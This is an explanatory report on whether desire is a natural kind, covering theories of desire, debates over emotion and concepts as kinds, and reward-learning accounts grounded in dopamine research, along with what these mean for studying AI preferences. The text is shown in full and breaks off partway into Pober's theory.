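# Is desire a natural kind, and does the answer matter for AI goals?

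## What desires, goals and natural kinds are

Desire is the state of mind we ascribe to people when we say that they want something, such as a drink of water or news of an old friend. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that state is, including whether it is a natural kind. A natural kind is a group whose members have enough in common, for a shared reason, that we can expect what we learn about some of them to hold for the rest. Gold is a natural kind, unlike the set of things that weigh exactly a kilogram. The question used to be about people and other animals, but it now comes up for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because researchers have begun to measure what AI systems prefer and because several arguments about the dangers of AI depend on what such a system would want.

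Suppose a language model, the sort of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to choose between outcomes A and B many times, and picks A nearly every time. Can we infer that it will work harder when A is at stake, make plans to bring A about, or protect its preference for A if someone tries to change it? If it were a person, most of us would say yes, or at least "probably", without much thought.

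Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the part about effort. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. From these choices they gave each outcome a score, or "utility", for each model. A bigger gap between two scores meant the model was more likely to pick the higher one. The scores predicted about 94% of the choices held back for checking. Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome found the work no better, on the whole, when that outcome was one of the model's favorites than when it was in the bottom third of the model's ranking. The models did write better when the prompt simply urged them to.

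In this experiment, then, how a model ranked tasks didn't predict how hard it tried. But the models may still have preferences in some sense. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked, and still found stable patterns. Models were more likely to choose the short version of a task when it was tedious, like alphabetizing, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they leave open whether the models feel anything. Preference in this sense involves much less than ordinary wanting. It doesn't even include trying hard, so *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the task a model chooses separately from the effort a judge sees in its answer.

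To make a language model, developers first train a large network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and other data. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Developers then post-train the model, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies as a growing source of recent improvements. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers call the score the "reward", though the model need not enjoy it or even represent it.

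An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. It acts, takes in the result and acts again until it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, that model can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. It's hard to describe such a system without saying what it is trying to do.

### The marks of desire

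The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have one right away, she will still feel the urge. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant. She keeps thinking about tea, and having some seems to her a good idea. Getting what she wants also changes her habits, though she might never notice. If the kiosk by the station sells excellent tea, she becomes a little more likely to walk that way tomorrow.

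Action, pleasure, attention, favorable judgment and learning are the marks of desire, the effects by which we normally recognize it. Whether any of them is essential is another matter, and most theories of desire pick one:

- Action: to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about.
- Pleasure: it is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be the case, and to dislike its seeming not to be.
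- Goodness: it is to believe the thing good or, in a more cautious version, for the thing to appear good to you.
- Attention: it is for the thought of the thing to keep coming back in a favorable light, so that you dwell on the reasons for it.
- Learning: it is to use representations of the thing to drive reward-based learning. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defends this view, and holds that desire is a single natural kind.

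The action theory is the most popular. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the nature of desire, call it a dogma that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed rather than defended. They retell a well-known problem case for it from Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to switch on any radio he comes across. He doesn't enjoy doing it, he doesn't want to hear music, and he sees nothing good in it. Quinn's intuition was that this man does not desire to turn on radios. Dennis Stampe's case of a tennis player is, if anything, harder for the theory. She believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and her nerves dispose her to serve in just that way, even though she very much wants to avoid a double fault.

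There are also desires that no action could serve, such as wanting pi to be a rational number or wanting never to have been born. A defender of the action theory can fairly reply that these are mere wishes, but then some of what we ordinarily call wanting isn't desire.

The rival theories face objections too. Pleasure can't be what desire is if, as many philosophers think, satisfied desires cause pleasure, because a cause can't be the same thing as its effect. Theories that tie desire to seeing something as good have trouble with rats, which seem to want to get away from cats, though it's doubtful that a rat represents anything as good. Someone who wants Ohio State to win a football game will pay attention to any talk of the game, not only to reasons for wanting the win. Schroeder's learning-based theory allows for a creature that wants sunny days without being glad of them or doing anything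 to get them, which many people find implausible. Some philosophers respond with holistic theories, on which a creature desires something if it has enough of the features that the other theories single out.

In Nora's case the choice of theory makes little practical difference, because the marks arrive together. With a language model it can make all the difference. Even the action theory, the least demanding on the subject of feelings, doesn't hand a desire to every model with a consistent ranking. It asks for a disposition to do *whatever* the model believes will bring the outcome about, and writing a better essay was one of those things in the experiment by Zhou and Ackerman. (The models may not have believed in the sponsor, of course. In that case the null result says less about what they want.)

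### Varieties of desire, and goals

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else. Both can have the same object. For example, a father may want his daughter to do well for her sake, and also because he would lose sleep if she were doing badly. The two kinds of desire can respond differently when circumstances change. Someone who wants money only to buy a house has no reason to want that money once someone gives them the house, but a miser, who wants money for its own sake, would still want it.

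Desires also differ in whether they are currently active. Nora's desire for tea is occurrent while it is moving her toward the kettle. Ben, another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them. For most of that time the desire is at the back of his mind, which makes it a standing desire. Some philosophers deny that standing desires are real desires and treat them as dispositions to produce occurrent ones. But standing desires seem to explain some of what people notice. A new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's eye because she already wanted to try new teas. If a language model has any desires while it is idle, they must be standing desires.

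Desires also differ in strength. Decision theorists have proved that a large enough set of pairwise preferences, in a minimally rational person, fixes how much that person prefers each thing to the others. Researchers who turn a model's choices into utilities rely on a similar idea. This approach measures strength by choices. One could just as well measure a desire by the pleasure its satisfaction would bring, or by how insistently it draws attention, and these measures need not agree. Even in people, the measures fluctuate. For example, a parent is less ready to act for a child when sleepy, though nobody concludes that the parent cares less.

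In this report, a goal is an outcome that a person or system tends to reach by varied routes and despite disturbance. Accounts differ on whether the system must also represent the outcome to itself. Goals and desires often go together, but not always. You can long to stay in bed while getting up and making breakfast, so you can desire something that isn't your goal at the time. A chess program that reaches checkmate against many different defenses has checkmate as a goal, and we can say this without supposing that it desires to win. Granting that an AI agent has goals therefore leaves open whether it has desires.

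### What makes a kind natural

Some groupings are arbitrary, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example in *Natural Kinds* (2008) of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Others, such as culinary vegetables, are sensible but reflect human interests. Natural kinds, such as zinc and iron, are usually distinguished by the inferences they support. If a few samples of iron can be magnetized, you may expect the same of the next piece. A shared property isn't enough to make a natural kind, since white things have little in common besides their whiteness. Philosophers have also proposed stricter requirements, such as having sharp boundaries or figuring in laws of nature, but these are more contentious.

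Water is the standard example of a kind with a hidden nature. People could identify it by its clarity and drinkability long before anyone knew it was H2O. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical makeup, "XYZ". Most philosophers who consider the case agree that XYZ isn't water. If they're right, a substance is water because of its molecular structure, which also explains the familiar properties. Those properties only help us identify it. Someone who thinks desire is like water will treat Nora's trips to the kettle and her pleasant thoughts as symptoms of something underneath.

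Findings about some members of a category may not hold for the others, as with jade. People long took jade to be one mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. Suppose you examine thousands of pieces of jade, find them all green, and conclude that jade is green. You then discover from your records that every piece was jadeite. You have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite, even though every sample was jade. If "desire" works like "jade", a finding about one sort of desire may give us no evidence about another.

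Many kinds in biology fit neither pattern. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that some natural kinds are clusters of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together. His main example is biological species. Members of a species resemble one another in anatomy, physiology and behavior, and in sexually reproducing species interbreeding helps maintain the resemblance. Members need not all share any single property. Some cases are also borderline, such as a population partway between a parent species and a new one, and Boyd thought a definition precise enough to exclude such cases would misdescribe evolution.

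This looks like a promising model for desire. The marks usually occur together in people, so perhaps something in us holds them together, and a creature that lacked one of them could still belong to the kind. But Carl Craver points out that whether two mechanisms count as the same is partly a matter of convention. This matters for AI because someone will have to decide whether reinforcement learning in a computer is the same mechanism as reward learning in a brain. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, objects to defining natural kinds as clusters, arguing that something can be a natural kind without being such a cluster, or such a cluster without being a natural kind. Chemical elements seem to be natural kinds of the first sort, since nuclear charge alone settles which element an atom belongs to. So if the marks of desire turned out not to form a cluster of Boyd's sort, that would count against only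 one way of being a natural kind.

### Three questions about desire

Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland have argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires relies on a mistaken theory, which neuroscience will eventually replace with a better one, just as later medicine abandoned the medieval theory of the four humors. On this view, Nora doesn't, strictly speaking, want tea, because there are no desires.

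Whether desire is one kind is a separate question from whether desires exist. Jade exists, although it isn't a single mineral. Similarly, it could be true that Nora wants tea even if "wants" covers several states with different causes. The answer matters for AI because if desire is a particular kind of brain state, no language model has desires, however it behaves. Functionalists hold instead that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in neurons or in silicon, so a machine could have desires. But if its machinery is very different from ours, there's less reason to expect that what psychologists have learned about human desire will hold for it.

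The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), argued in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* that "desire" is not a natural kind term like "water", because the nature of desire is not hidden from ordinary understanding. Wetness may be only a clue that something is water, but he thought the power to cause behavior and pleasure is essential to desire, which "wears its essence on its sleeve." A reader replied in the comments that the conclusion was too quick. The reader argued that whether a kind is natural depends on how the world is, not on what we know about it, so a natural kind might have an essence that isn't hidden. The reader admitted that this was controversial, but the point seems right if natural kinds are groupings that support inference. Psychologists could find reliable generalizations about desire even if there were nothing more to it than the features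 everybody already knows.

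## Why emotion and concept have been said not to be natural kinds

The dispute about desire resembles earlier ones about emotion and concepts. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that emotion is not a single kind of thing and that psychologists should stop using the word as a scientific term. Edouard Machery later argued the same about concepts, the stored knowledge we use to classify things and reason about them. Anyone who thinks "desire" covers several different states will probably argue in much the same way, and will face the same objections.

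### Griffiths on emotion

In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths uses two cases to restate the argument of his book. In the first, you are waiting in line outside a nightclub when someone pokes you hard in the back. You spin around with a threatening look, ready to fight, but your anger ends when you see that a woman has tripped and is smiling in apology. In the second, you and your spouse have been finding fault with each other for a long time. One day you think about where the marriage is heading, and you feel a deep guilt.

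The anger outside the nightclub is what he calls an affect program, a short, automatic response that starts before the brain has finished working out what happened. It runs on old brain structures that we share with many other vertebrates, and it occurs in every human culture. The guilt draws on much more information and lasts longer. It can affect which demands a person gives in to during a negotiation with divorce lawyers. In steps, the argument is:

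1. Fear and anger of the basic sort are affect programs.
2. Other emotions, such as guilt over a marriage, depend on higher cognition (slower and more complex thinking), and they aren't just blends of affect programs.
3. No one mechanism covers both, so what psychologists learn about affect programs may not hold for the other emotions.
4. So emotion isn't a natural kind, and scientific categories should be.
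5. Psychologists should therefore drop "emotion" as a scientific term and study the narrower categories separately.

Griffiths doesn't deny that people get angry or feel guilty, or that "emotion" has a definition. "Vitamin" also has a definition, roughly a chemical that we need but can't make for ourselves under ordinary conditions. But vitamins do very different things in the body, and we would learn little by investigating the nature of vitamins in general.

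The best evidence for separate mechanisms is that each can work without the other. A cockroach in your drink will disgust you even if you know it has been sterilized. Conversely, people with "flattened affect" can apparently judge what a situation means for them without having the usual bodily response. This makes a good case for at least two mechanisms, but it's less clear that they are as separate as the argument requires. Griffiths admits that little is known about the complex emotions and allows that they may contain affect programs as parts. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compares basic emotions to shots of liquor and complex ones to cocktails. If he's right, all emotions have an ingredient in common, and the question is how much that ingredient explains.

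One could also try to unite emotions by what they do. For example, every sort of fear is a response to danger. Griffiths thinks this is the wrong sort of unity for psychology, which looks for the mechanisms behind behavior. Bat wings and bird wings do the same job, but they have very different internal structures because they evolved separately. Fear in rats and fear in octopuses may be like that too. Human fear and chimpanzee fear come from a common ancestor, so we can expect similar mechanisms even where people and chimpanzees fear different things. AI systems don't share an ancestor with us. If one of them has a state that does the job of a desire, this reasoning gives us no grounds to expect the same machinery underneath. (Language models do learn from human writing, but two systems can produce the same sentence in different ways.)

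Louis Charland disputed the third step, arguing that all emotions are felt, evaluative states and that this is enough to make them one kind. Griffiths replied that the class of felt states is much too big, since it covers hunger, thirst and pain and "probably includes desires and preferences." So Charland can treat emotion as one kind only if that kind also includes many other states, probably including desire.

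Martha Nussbaum proposed that all emotions are judgments of value, but Griffiths thinks this misdescribes the fast ones. On his account, when a soccer player whirls around on an opponent who has just grabbed his jersey, a single state in the player's brain both registers the offense and starts the response. He doesn't first form a belief that he has been wronged and then combine it with a desire to retaliate. If Griffiths is right about such cases, some of what drives our behavior doesn't divide into beliefs and desires.

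### Barrett on anger, sadness and fear

Griffiths thought that affect programs, at least, were natural kinds. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubted even this. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), she looked at the signs that are supposed to go together in an emotion. If anger has its own mechanism, then a scowl, a rise in blood pressure, an urge to hit someone and a feeling of anger should tend to occur together, and when one is strong the others should be too.

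In the studies Barrett reviewed, the signs of an emotion were often only weakly correlated, and some studies found no relationship or a negative one. The strongest correlations were usually between people's facial expressions and what they said they felt. One study found effect sizes of .34 to .52 for anger and sadness, and another found .73 and .74 for amusement and sadness, where higher numbers mean a closer match. The match was closer, at .76 to .90, when researchers looked only at how pleasant and how intense the experience was, not at the particular emotion. No single study had measured face, voice, body, action and feeling together.

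Several explanations for the weak correlations are compatible with emotions being natural kinds. People may hide their expressions, the heart may react on a different timescale from the face, and films or pictures in a laboratory may be too weak to set off a full emotion. Barrett grants that any of these may be correct, but she finds it equally plausible that the clusters don't exist. She also grants that weak correlations don't settle the matter by themselves. A single mechanism could make one angry person shout at other drivers and another sit seething in a boardroom, but someone would still have to find that mechanism.

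Barrett's premise is therefore quite different from Griffiths's. Griffiths argues that "emotion" covers states with different mechanisms, which could be true even if every case of basic anger looked alike. Barrett argues that the signs of anger don't reliably occur together. Both think the everyday word "anger" probably doesn't name a natural kind, but Griffiths thinks there is a natural kind among the things it covers.

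This is also how he has defended basic emotions against her. Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, argue that only some forms of anger and fear are biologically basic. If so, a study that mixes basic anger with other sorts could easily find weak correlations among the signs of anger, even if the signs of basic anger correlate strongly. That is a fair point, but if researchers may keep splitting anger until they reach a group whose signs match, they will always find one. They need to say in advance which cases count as basic.

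Barrett proposed that researchers focus on "core affect," which is roughly how pleasant and how activated a person feels. Andrea Scarantino objected that, on the evidence Barrett cites, neither core affect nor the everyday emotions qualify as natural kinds, and he argued that researchers should split both into narrower groups. In a later article, *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, he concluded that scientists can keep studying distinct emotions as long as they are willing to redraw the traditional categories.

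In 2011 Heather Lench and two colleagues pooled many experiments that set out to make people happy, sad, angry or anxious. They concluded that each emotion brings its own changes in thinking, behavior, experience and physiology, as the natural-kind view predicts. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013), in *The hundred-year emotion war*, replied that this did not settle the question. One reason for caution is that averages can differ between angry and sad groups even if the signs of anger rarely occur together in any one person.

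Griffiths used the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's work on fear in rats as one example of a finding that carries over to people. LeDoux now says it was a mistake to call the rats' threat-detecting circuits a "fear system," because he has come to think that emotions are always conscious feelings and that scientists can't determine whether rats have them. He has mostly changed what he calls fear, and the circuits may still be similar in rats and people.

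In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) disagrees with LeDoux and describes an experiment in which people glimpsed happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported moods didn't change, but thirsty participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces. Berridge acknowledges that reacting to a glimpsed face isn't a full emotion. But if emotional reactions can go unfelt, Charland can't use feeling to unify the category. Berridge also concludes that fear and disgust overlap in the brain but have important differences. This doesn't fully support either the view that each emotion has a separate circuit or the view that the brain doesn't distinguish them.

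### Machery on concepts

Machery made his case in the 2009 book *Doing without Concepts* and summarized it a year later in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*. By a concept of dogs he means the knowledge about dogs that comes to mind by default when you classify an animal as a dog or reason about dogs. He argues that most of us have at least three such bodies of knowledge:

- a prototype, which records what dogs are typically like
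- a set of exemplars, or memories of particular dogs
- a theory, which includes what we know about why dogs are as they are.

Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories contain different sorts of information, that the mind often uses them in different processes, and that we probably acquire them in different ways. Few findings about one will therefore hold for the others, so "concept" doesn't pick out a natural kind.

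Part of Machery's evidence comes from how people generalize. Most people more readily conclude that all birds have a property when told that robins have it than when told that penguins do, because robins are more typical birds. Prototypes or exemplars explain this well. But when researchers asked landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers to judge similar inferences about trees, these experts often ignored how typical a tree was and reasoned about what might cause it to have the property, which looks like the use of a theory. Each of the three structures best explains some of the results, and Machery takes this as evidence that we have all three.

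Machery also reports a study in which many people agreed both that "in a sense" tomatoes are a fruit and that "in a sense" they are not. Between 20% and 80% of participants accepted such pairs, depending on the sentences. He thinks people consult their theory of tomatoes for one answer and their prototype for the other. But the phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for a reading that makes the sentence true, and Machery concedes there is no clear evidence that they would accept both sentences without it.

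Several critics think Machery's evidence for separate structures and processes is weaker than he says. Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz point out that some of the experiments he uses to support prototypes don't rule out a theory with exemplars alone. In *A Response to Machery's Response*, Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that Machery hasn't shown that prototypes and exemplars work through distinct processes, and say that he responded by weakening his argument. David Danks has shown that a single mathematical framework, graphical models, can represent prototypes, exemplars and theories. This undercuts the claim that no one theory could fit all the behavior, but it doesn't show that the brain has only one mechanism, since the same mathematics can describe very different mechanisms.

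### From several mechanisms to dropping the word

Griffiths and Machery make the same kind of argument. One word covers states with several different mechanisms, so few interesting generalizations hold for all of them. Scientific terms are supposed to help us generalize, so scientists should drop the word or split it into narrower ones. Murphy and Stich, in *Griffiths, Elimination and Psychopathology*, suggest that this reasoning might apply to many other psychological concepts, and they try it on mental disorders. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the method behind it. You take the causal role we associate with a mental state and look for whatever plays that role in the brain. If you find a natural kind, you identify the mental state with it, and if you don't, you drop the term from your science. The method doesn't always lead to elimination, and Pober is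 one of several philosophers who think desire is a natural kind.

The most disputed step is the inference that a word should be dropped because it covers several mechanisms. Machery was surprised that so few of his commentators objected to the claim that there are several kinds of concept, but most rejected his conclusion that psychologists should eliminate the term. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, reports that most philosophers and cognitive scientists still consider the term indispensable.

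Machery's proposal is practical. If a term fails to pick out a natural kind, he says, there is a presumption against it, but scientists should weigh the advantages and disadvantages of keeping it before they drop it. Unlike Churchland, who denies that beliefs and desires exist, Machery doesn't deny that concepts exist. He thinks the term "concept" leads psychologists to look for a single theory where there isn't one, and that they could say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition" on the rare occasions when they need a general term.

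Other researchers would keep the general terms. Justin Couchman and his colleagues argue that all the ways of forming concepts serve one goal, sorting the world into useful groups, and that researchers need the general word to ask how different species or age groups achieve it. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio prefers to keep the traditional vocabulary of emotion for now, so that researchers can understand one another while the classification is still changing. A category can also be useful to one science and useless to another. Ecologists have good reason to group wolves and spiders as predators, even though they catch their prey by very different means. Brigandt, in *Natural Kinds and Concepts*, argues that any account of natural kinds has to consider what scientists are trying to do with them.

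Daniel Weiskopf argues in *The plurality of concepts* (2009) that several kinds of mental representation serve as concepts and that the context determines which one we use, but he denies that this is a reason to give up the general category. He thinks some generalizations hold for all concepts. For example, we store them in long-term memory, and we can combine them, as when we put "wooden" and "spoon" together. Machery replies that prototypes, exemplars and theories play different parts in combination, and that different rules probably govern how we store and retrieve them.

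In *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, the philosopher Henry Taylor (2018) thinks that Boyd's account of natural kinds can't settle exchanges like this one, though both sides rely on it. Boyd requires a "large" number of shared properties but doesn't say how many, or how finely to describe them. All concepts combine in the same way under a coarse description, but not under a fine one. The same problem affects Charland and Griffiths's disagreement over felt states.

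Taylor suggests looking instead at whether the general category helps psychologists predict and explain. One of his examples is research on emotion in lambs. The general idea that emotions are evaluations of a situation led researchers to expect emotional behavior in lambs. But they tested narrower predictions: a sudden event should startle a lamb and raise its heart rate, while a new object should make it look toward the object and cause its heart rate to vary. The general category "concept" also helps only modestly. One theory of how people understand new phrases assumes that we can combine all sorts of concepts. But its prediction that people will take a "cactus fish" to be a prickly fish depends on prototypes in particular, because prickliness is typical of cacti.

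He concludes that there is at present no fact of the matter about whether emotion and concept are natural kinds. If so, their status as kinds can't justify dropping the words or keeping them. It may be simpler to stop asking for a yes or no. Griffiths himself says that categories can be more or less natural, and only relative to a range of properties. "Domestic pet" is a poor category for studying anatomy but might be a good one for studying domestication. We then need to know which predictions a category supports and how reliable they are.

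### What the argument would need in the case of desire

To make this argument about desire, someone would first have to show that its marks have different causes. The most convincing evidence would be dissociations in both directions, such as animals that pursue something without enjoying it and others that enjoy it without pursuing it. Berridge argues that being drawn to a reward is separable from enjoying it and from desiring it on reflection. The explanations Barrett considered for why marks with a common cause might not appear together apply here too. For example, someone who wants a cigarette and doesn't reach for one may just be holding back.

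To argue that desire is not a natural kind, one would also have to show that we can usually infer little about one mark of desire from findings about another. That may not be true of healthy people, since Berridge says that "wanting" ordinarily adds urgency to the desires they have on reflection, even though the two can separate in addiction. Desire could then still be one of Boyd's clusters, even if it involves many mechanisms. A language model may lack whatever keeps the marks together in people, so researchers would have to test separately whether they occur together in models.

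Even if the marks of desire turned out to be largely independent, that would be a better reason to divide the word "desire" into several senses than to drop it. Justifying dropping it would require examples in which using the word had led researchers to wrong predictions, and a set of narrower terms that led to better ones.

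## The reward theory of desire as a single natural kind

Griffiths looked for a single mechanism behind all emotions and concluded that there isn't one. A few philosophers have applied the same method to desire and concluded that desire does have a single mechanism. They use the marks of desire only to fix the word's reference, that is, to pick out what they are talking about. They then look in the brain for a common cause of those marks. If one system causes most of them, desire is a state of that system.

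### Pleasure or learning?

Carolyn Morillo argued this way in 1990. She started from the idea that desires explain actions, which they could hardly do if a desire were just a tendency to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she then turned to neuroscience. Certain cells deep in the brain, known as the reward system, release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Morillo held that this release is pleasure and that it combines with beliefs to cause action. Since desires are supposed to cause action in the same way, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. An obvious difficulty is that a desire can last longer than any episode of pleasure. Ben wanted his new skates for months, and he surely wasn't enjoying anything for all that time.

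Timothy Schroeder also settled on the reward system in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, but he disagreed with Morillo about what it does. Pleasure tends to accompany dopamine release, and drugs or electrodes that stimulate the system cause pleasure. But we would expect the same if dopamine release were only one of the usual causes of pleasure, and there is some evidence that it is only a cause. Some drugs give pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy sweet food.

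Schroeder argued that the reward system's real function is to drive learning. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine cells. The hearing areas of the rats' brains reorganized to process that pitch better. This didn't happen when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors in those areas. The rats learned without having to do anything, so the reward system can sharpen perception as well as change behavior.

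The evidence against Morillo is also a minor problem for Schroeder. If rats can enjoy sugar without a reward system, that system isn't the only cause of pleasure, though Schroeder claims only that it is the normal one. The case for linking the system to action looks stronger. Severe Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells and can leave people unable to move voluntarily. Tan points out that they don't regain the ability by reflecting that it would be best to move.

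But this shows only that desires need dopamine to produce action. If you cut an office's only telephone line, no orders will get out, but that doesn't mean the orders came from the telephone. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *In Praise of Desire*, a later book by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, makes this objection. The reviewer thinks that some desires may come from the reward system and others from our judgments about what would be best. That would help to explain self-control, since the second sort of desire would let us resist the first. It would also mean that desire is two kinds of thing, as jade is two minerals, rather than a single kind like water.

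### How Juan learns to dance

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) presents intrinsic desires as a natural kind of brain state that commonly causes impulses to act but doesn't have to. Their thesis is that to desire P intrinsically is to constitute P as a reward. Your brain makes P a reward in this technical sense, whether or not you earned it, by responding to the perception or thought that P has come about with a signal that strengthens or weakens your dispositions.

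The reward theory allows for standing desires. Pober compares the brain's organization to a light bulb wired to a switch. Thinking that P has come about flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light. The wiring is there when the light is off, so Ben can want his skates while he is asleep.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. The partner moves toward him, he takes a matching step back, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward. He probably wants the smile because it shows that his partner approves of him. In that case, he intrinsically desires approval, and the smile is just one form approval can take.

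Let's put some made-up numbers on this. Suppose that Juan's reward system expected a reward of 0.2 from the step, and that the smile is worth 1.0. The learning signal is the prediction error:

Prediction error = reward received − reward expected = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8

His reward system then raises its expectation by some fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate. If it is 0.1, then:

New expectation = 0.2 + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28

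The signal also makes Juan a little more likely to take the same step the next time his partner approaches. If the partner smiles every time, the expectation will be about 0.90 after twenty smiles, and the next smile will produce an error of about 0.10. If the partner does not smile the next time, the error will be about −0.90 and the expectation will fall to about 0.81.

Juan may want approval as much at the twentieth smile as at the first, even though he learns much less from the twentieth. So the size of the learning signal alone can't measure the strength of his desire. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, his desire is whatever makes a smile worth 1.0 to him rather than zero.

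The cells that send the signal are in two neighboring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. According to a review of his 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's model places many of our desires in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Representations there of things in the world can set off the dopamine cells. The dopamine acts on the striatum, where it helps select actions and build habits, and on a part of the cingulate cortex where Schroeder locates pleasure. The reviewer finds the part about action and learning well supported, at least as a first approximation, but doesn't think the studies Schroeder cites show that pleasure has a single location.

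The same reviewer makes two objections unrelated to anatomy. One is that Schroeder uses "reward" in two senses. A reward in the ordinary sense is something you want and have usually worked for or deserve, while in the technical sense it is whatever strengthens a disposition, even if you don't notice. Schroeder infers that we can learn what desire is from the science of reinforcement, because being rewarded means getting what you desire. The inference works only if the two senses are equivalent.

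The other objection concerns hunger. How much we want food depends on how recently we ate, and Schroeder thinks intrinsic desires are more stable than that. He therefore argues that we want food as a means to satisfying unconscious desires for, among other things, steady blood sugar. But a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants to eat it for its own sake. If the theory classifies such a typical intrinsic desire as instrumental, we have some reason to doubt that it describes what we ordinarily mean by desire.

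### What dopamine signals

Schroeder's account relies on the idea that dopamine carries a reward signal. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague recorded dopamine cells in monkeys. Between 55% and 80% of the cells fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, less when an expected one failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a fully expected one came. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes this as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

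Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light means food, and researchers then add a sound to the light, the rat learns little about the sound, an effect called blocking. The usual explanation is that the light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. Steinberg and colleagues found that rats did learn about the added cue if researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine cells.

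In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine instead conveys what causes what. In their model, when a reward arrives, the animal looks back and learns which cues came before it. On the standard view, the animal predicts a reward from a cue and learns from any difference between the prediction and the actual reward.

Some members of the same group have since reported a result that the standard models don't predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited about ten minutes needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. In the standard models, the modeler chooses the learning rate, and nothing in the models implies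 that it should grow in proportion to the wait.

Other evidence favors the standard view. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards to weaken an association they had already learned. Rewards that came without warning weakened it more than rewards that followed a different cue. Qian and colleagues took this as a sign that animals predict future rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this, arguing that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, which would have protected the original association. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, dopamine release in mice best fitted models in which the animal estimates the probabilities of hidden features of its situation and uses those estimates to predict rewards. Neither side has yet explained all the results.

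The reward theory of desire is probably compatible with either outcome, because on both accounts dopamine helps animals learn from rewards. Discoveries that dopamine also drives other kinds of learning are more of a problem. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues that had never come with a reward. If anything that triggers a dopamine learning signal counted as a reward, the theory would imply that these rats desire the neutral cues.

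Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found another dopamine signal in mice that had to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine at the back of the striatum tracked how unexpected the mouse's movement was, given the sound. It didn't respond when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers artificially boosted it as a mouse moved, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice after the same sound. This looks like a mechanism for repeating past actions, whether or not they led to a reward.

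Schroeder's defenders can reply that desire is tied only to the signals that concern reward. But they must then pick out those signals by what they do, since all the signals use the same chemical. It is also unclear why learning should be the essential part. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues that brief bursts of dopamine also prompt behavior directly. If so, one could just as well treat the prompting as essential and the learning as a common effect.

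### Marge and the frog legs

Pober, in a paper accepted for publication in 2024, agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks they chose the wrong states. They identify desire with the part of the system that registers how much reward is arriving, while Pober identifies it with the part that forms expectations about how much will arrive.

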